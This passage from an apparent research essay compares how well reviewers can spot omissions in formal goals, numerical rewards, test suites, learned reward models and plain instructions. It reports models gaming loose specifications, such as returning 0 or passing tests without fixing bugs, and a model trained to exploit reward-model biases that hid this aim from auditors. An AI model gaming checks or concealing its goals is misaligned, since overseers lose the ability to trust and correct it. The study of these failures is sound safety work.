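| Give no reward for altering the task or skipping the proof | Model | Tampering | Programs that meet a loose specification |
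| Use comparator and a second checker | Checker | Proofs that exploit a fault in Lean | Statements that don't say what was meant |

Penalties for tampering are necessary but can't make up for a loose specification. Tan's penalties were in place from the start, but the model still returned 0 because that broke no rule. Tightening the specification removes the reward for returning 0.

Helff and colleagues suggest that a model may keep using shortcuts it learned in training after deployment. If so, a stricter checker introduced then would reject the shortcuts, but the model might not know how to do the task properly. Developers should therefore tighten the specification before training, or be prepared to retrain the model.

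A model might also help by reporting a loose specification. In Tan's experiments, the model could only submit code, and it would have risked losing the reward by attempting the harder program the user wanted. When GPT-5 had the option to flag a coding task with contradictory tests, it cheated much less often. Training could offer a similar option for loose specifications and reward the model when a person agrees that the specification needs work.

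## Whether the same errors are easier to find in tests and learned goals

A formal goal can leave something out, but so can any other description of a task. The formal language helps if reviewers can find the same omission more easily in it than in the alternatives.

### One omission in five formats

Suppose a user wants a robot to move two cups from the dinner table to the dishwasher. The user also doesn't want it to break anything else, such as the vase on the table, but never writes that down. An engineer could express the task in at least five ways.

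| Format | The task as written | What a reviewer could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Formal goal | *cup1-in-dishwasher* and *cup2-in-dishwasher* | The facts it names, and whether some plan reaches it with the vase broken |
| Numerical reward | 10 points for each cup in the dishwasher, minus 0.1 for each second | The terms, and the total for any run the reviewer describes |
| Test suite | 20 simulated kitchens, each with a check that both cups end up in the dishwasher | The kitchens and checks, and whether a robot that breaks the vase passes |
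| Learned reward model | A network trained on people's choices between pairs of videos | The videos and choices, and the network's scores for new videos |
| Plain-language instruction | "Put the cups in the dishwasher" | The sentence, and what a particular model does with it in trials |

A planner can search for a plan that breaks the vase and still satisfies the formal goal. If it finds one, the reviewer knows for certain that the goal allows this.

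To fix the reward, an engineer has to work out how large the penalty for breakage should be. A careful run that takes 40 seconds scores 20 − 4 = 16 points, while a hurried run that takes 20 seconds and breaks the vase scores 18. Subtracting one point for any breakage would still leave the hurried run ahead, with 17. The penalty has to be more than 2 points here, and more than 8 in a house where the careful run takes 100 seconds. Adding *vase-intact* to a formal goal avoids this problem because a plan must make every part of the goal true.

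A reviewer can check the test suite by submitting a robot program that always breaks the vase. If the program passes, the engineer can add a check, but the new check covers only those 20 kitchens.

The reward model may have learned the missing wish. If some videos showed a broken vase, people probably chose the other video, and the model may have learned to give breakages a low score. If none did, nobody knows how it will score a broken vase. A reviewer can compare its scores for two videos that differ only in whether the vase breaks, but the result might not hold for other objects, such as a lamp.

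The instruction is by far the easiest of the five to read, but it is the hardest to test for everything it permits. A capable language model would probably avoid the vase without being told. The instruction doesn't guarantee this, though, and the next version of the model may interpret it differently.

Omissions are therefore easiest to test for in a formal goal, but a planner will never fill them in. A reward model or language model might, but the reviewer can't confirm that it always will.

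Some omissions happen before anyone chooses a format for the goal, because people misjudge what the machine can do. A user who thinks the robot's arm can't reach the vase won't mention the vase, whether they write the goal as a formula or as a sentence.

Nobody seems to have given reviewers the same omission in all five formats and counted how many found it. Each available study covers one format, and the tasks and kinds of error usually differ between studies.

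### Rewards that experts designed by trial and error

Numerical rewards are also written goals, and the people who design them often get them wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The aim is for the agent to be hungry at as few of the 200 steps as possible. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

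Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. A correct reward follows directly from the aim and gives 1 point for each step when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants tried to guide the agent with other rewards or penalties, and 53% submitted a reward that didn't encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the behaviour that earned the most reward was not what the task called for.

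One participant submitted these numbers:

| State | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The way to maximise the numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though they look reasonable as a ranking of the four states. The reason is clearest when the food is in the opposite corner, nine steps away, because the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way (1 − 0.9⁹). If it does, it can't eat, and it loses a point at every step until it gets back to the water. Staying at the water earns 0.3 points on most steps.

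Most of the experts (83%) talked about choosing rewards by how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its rewards over time. A reviewer who judged the rewards the same way would probably approve the same mistakes.

Watching the trained agent wasn't a reliable check either. 83% of the rewards were right when the food and water were in adjacent corners, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who happened to get an easy layout could see good behaviour from a bad reward, like the user whose three blocks all started on the table.

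The choice of algorithm also made rewards harder to judge. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One rejected reward led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training runs, while the one its designer submitted led to about 1,000 with the same algorithm. The researchers also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, then ranked them again after changing how much the agents valued later rewards. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). If an agent behaves badly, the designer can't easily tell whether the reward or the settings are at fault.

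The researchers easily found the wrong rewards by using a computer to calculate the best behaviour for each reward and compare its results with those of the correct one, which is practical in a grid this small. The participants could in principle have done the same before training anything. The study covers only one simple task, but it suggests that writing a goal in symbols gives little protection against errors unless somebody also works out what the symbols imply.

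### Attacking a test suite

Tests are easier to understand than a reward because each one describes a particular case, but it is hard to know what the tests allow in cases they don't cover. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured this by having AI models attack the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the SWE-bench bug reports.

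For each task, the attacker model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the project's own fix (the reference patch). It proposed up to three patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Another model wrote a program that ran each passing patch on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch on any of those inputs.

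| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference appeared on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in all three rows. The measured rate changed because a task counts as hackable only if the attacker finds a patch that exploits it. Suppose a weak attacker exploits a gap on 5% of its attempts and a strong one on 50%. With three attempts each, they will find the gap about 14% and 88% of the time. A low rate may mean that the tests are good or that the attacker is poor. More attempts also raise the rate. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs, but counting every task it exploited in at least one run gives 35 of 49, or 71%.

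The rates may also be too high because a patch that differs from the reference can still be a valid fix, which is why the stricter figures in the last column are useful. The attacker also sees part of the reference, which gives it help that a model in training wouldn't have. The tasks come from only two software projects, so the rates may not apply to others.

Some of the patches were plainly wrong, such as one that set the encryption options for a database connection only when the file names exactly matched those in the test. But other passing patches turned out to be right. The rate fell from 28.6% in an earlier version of the audit to 22.4% after Rajan removed three tasks whose supposed exploits were the correct fix. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference, 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched it.

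The fact that tests permit wrong fixes doesn't show how often models submit them when nobody asks them to cheat. Rajan also examined 873 passing attempts from a collection that developers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the reference on an input from the bug report, but a model reviewer judged only 6.9% to be wrong fixes. AI reviewers confirmed 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches on the leaderboard of another benchmark, DeepSWE. No person checked these judgments.

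A reviewer can test a proposed repair by running it on one program that should pass and one that should fail, just as with a formal specification. This check was essential because 62% of the new tests that a language model wrote to close the gaps rejected the reference patch. In one run, an AI judge classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

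Good tests can close a known gap completely. One of the deliberately faulty code checkers in Ray's experiments accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It accepted 26 once it stopped counting printed text as an answer, and none after Ray added hidden tests.

Formal specifications have one clear advantage over tests. *DafnyCert* can sometimes prove that a specification allows only one output for each input. No program that meets such a specification can return anything else. A finite test suite can't guarantee this for a program with unlimited possible inputs.

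Loose tests also don't always do much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks. Half the copies earned their rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and half from a different set of about 105 per task. After 400 training steps, the copies with more tests were only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new tasks. The original tests had inflated the training scores by 8.37 points, so they distorted the scores more than they harmed the model.

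Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and about 48% contained real bugs. The share of such passes didn't grow during training, and the same wrong outputs had already appeared in samples from untrained models, so the model probably hadn't learned to look for gaps in the tests. But the models were small and the runs were short. Rajan's results suggest that stronger models find more gaps when they look for them, and the Dafny model that returned 0 for every input shows how training can reward a loose specification.

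Zhang could predict before training where the wrong rewards would occur, which is the most useful finding for a reviewer. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the wrong rewards in training. Developers could do the same with formal specifications if they had a second, stricter specification to compare against.

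### Looking for errors in a reward model

Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train a language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. At first the score and the quality of the answers both rise. If training continues too long, the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it occurs across training methods and model sizes, and that collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model slows it, with diminishing returns.

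More data does help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on how much the quality of answers can improve. It grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the original model. If K is smaller than log M, further training can still help. If K is larger, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support further gains.

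In the experiments, the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were proportional to √log M, that 500-fold increase would raise the gain by about 40%, and doubling the gain from its level at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion. For the smallest reward model tested, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, but even then 500 times as much data would only about double the gain. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges, so the figures for people might differ. Still, collecting more comparisons is a poor way to fix an omission that an engineer could correct in a formula by adding one condition, once somebody had noticed it.

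Reviewers can test for a reward model's preferences, though they can't read them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by changing one feature of an answer at a time. On average, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by 22.6% when it expressed uncertainty. An older model favoured long answers. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove that preference, but these models were biased against long answers and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

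In a written reward, a preference for length would probably be a visible term that an engineer could delete. As a partial substitute, Fein and colleagues identified a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponded to the bias and removed it. This worked for length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of the answers, but it didn't work well for flattery or a preference for particular language models' styles.

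Reviewers also have to think of a bias before they can test for it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model suggest and refine possible biases. They found that one leading reward model often favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which explains a reward model's choices in words, identified six potential faults from 50 pairs of answers. Further training on the results made the reward models more robust. These tools make faults much easier to find, but they can't show that none remain.

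The errors are common enough to make such tools worthwhile. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models that judge answers disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations across the biases tested, which included vagueness and jargon.

An odd preference can go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began using more metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the reward, so it may not have been a typical reward model.

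The written instruction for that personality asked for playful language, but the part OpenAI published didn't mention goblins. Someone could have read it carefully without predicting that the model would bring them up. People noticed the habit in the model's answers, and investigators found the cause only by comparing answers that used words like "goblin" with answers that didn't. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI reduced the habit in its coding tool by adding another written instruction, which anyone could read and some users could remove.

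### When the trained system has a different goal

Even a correct reward doesn't show what the trained system is trying to do. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *base objective* for what training rewards. If the trained network itself searches for ways to reach some goal, the paper calls that goal its *mesa-objective*. The two may lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards.

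This was mostly theory in 2019. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated a related failure in simple video games, which they called goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward was correct, but during training the agent could earn it equally well by heading for the coin or for the end of the level. Reasoning shortcuts have the same cause, since the training data fits both the right meaning of a symbol and a wrong one.

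Another 2022 paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues, described an agent that learned to follow a partner who visited coloured spheres in the right order. When a new partner visited them in the wrong order, the agent still followed and lost reward. These experiments show that an agent can competently pursue the wrong thing, but not that its network contains a goal in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues meant.

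In later work on language models, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to please reward models by exploiting their biases. Tests on unfamiliar cases indicated that it had learned this as a general aim, and it hid the aim from automated questioning. Simple methods that used only the model's answers failed to uncover it. One internal feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited a bias, but the researchers weren't sure that finding this feature would have led an auditor to the hidden aim. Because they had deliberately trained the aim into the model, the result shows that such an aim can stay hidden but doesn't show how often one arises.

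The goblins are a milder, unplanned example. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of the creatures increased in those answers, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality. Reusing the model's answers as training data may have helped spread the habit. A reviewer who knew where the reward applied would still have been wrong about where its effects would appear. Rajan cites a more serious case from 2025 research, in which models that learned to cheat in coding tasks became more broadly misaligned.

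A planner has no separately learned goal, so it avoids this gap, though its written goal, detectors or domain file can still be wrong. If a language model wrote the goal, that model's tendencies may have influenced it, but someone can at least check the goal before the planner starts.

### What the separate studies allow

The closest comparison between formats comes from studies of how well people read them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) used the same food-and-water task as Booth and colleagues. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of numerical rewards and chose which better matched an expert's preferences. They could also see 12 example runs ranked by the expert. With no other help, 65% of the time they picked the reward that produced better agents. In the study by Hurley and colleagues, which also had two possible answers, people who only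 read temporal logic specifications were right 62% of the time.

The tasks differ too much for the three-percentage-point gap to mean anything. But neither result is far above the 50% that guessing would give, so there is no sign that formulas are much easier or harder to judge by reading than numerical rewards.

The practitioners did far better, at 93%, when they also saw a score for how closely each reward matched the expert's ranking. In the paper's driving example, a reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving that is safe 90% of the time and ends in a crash 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked. The reward's ranking matches theirs on five of the six possible pairs of these four options and differs on one. The score is therefore (5 − 1)/6,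 or about 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

This suggests the kind of check may matter more than the format. A reviewer could rank runs in the same way to test a formal goal or a reward model. Participants in Hurley and colleagues' study barely benefited from drawing their own plans, perhaps because nobody had told them which behaviours were acceptable. The 93% is probably optimistic. The researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the task's true measure of success, so it contained no mistakes, and they didn't count the time a real expert would need to produce one.

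Comparing error rates is much less informative because the searches used different methods. One search used small automatic changes and a person's judgment of the surviving mutants, and found weak specifications in five of 24 Dafny files, or about 21%. In the other, Sonnet 4 was trying to cheat and could exploit a similar share of coding tasks, 22.4%, but that figure more than doubled with a stronger attacker.

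A fair experiment would express the same wishes in each format and plant the same omissions. Each group of reviewers would get one format, the same time and the best tools available for that format. Some of the goals would have to be correct, so that a reviewer who rejected everything wouldn't get a perfect score.
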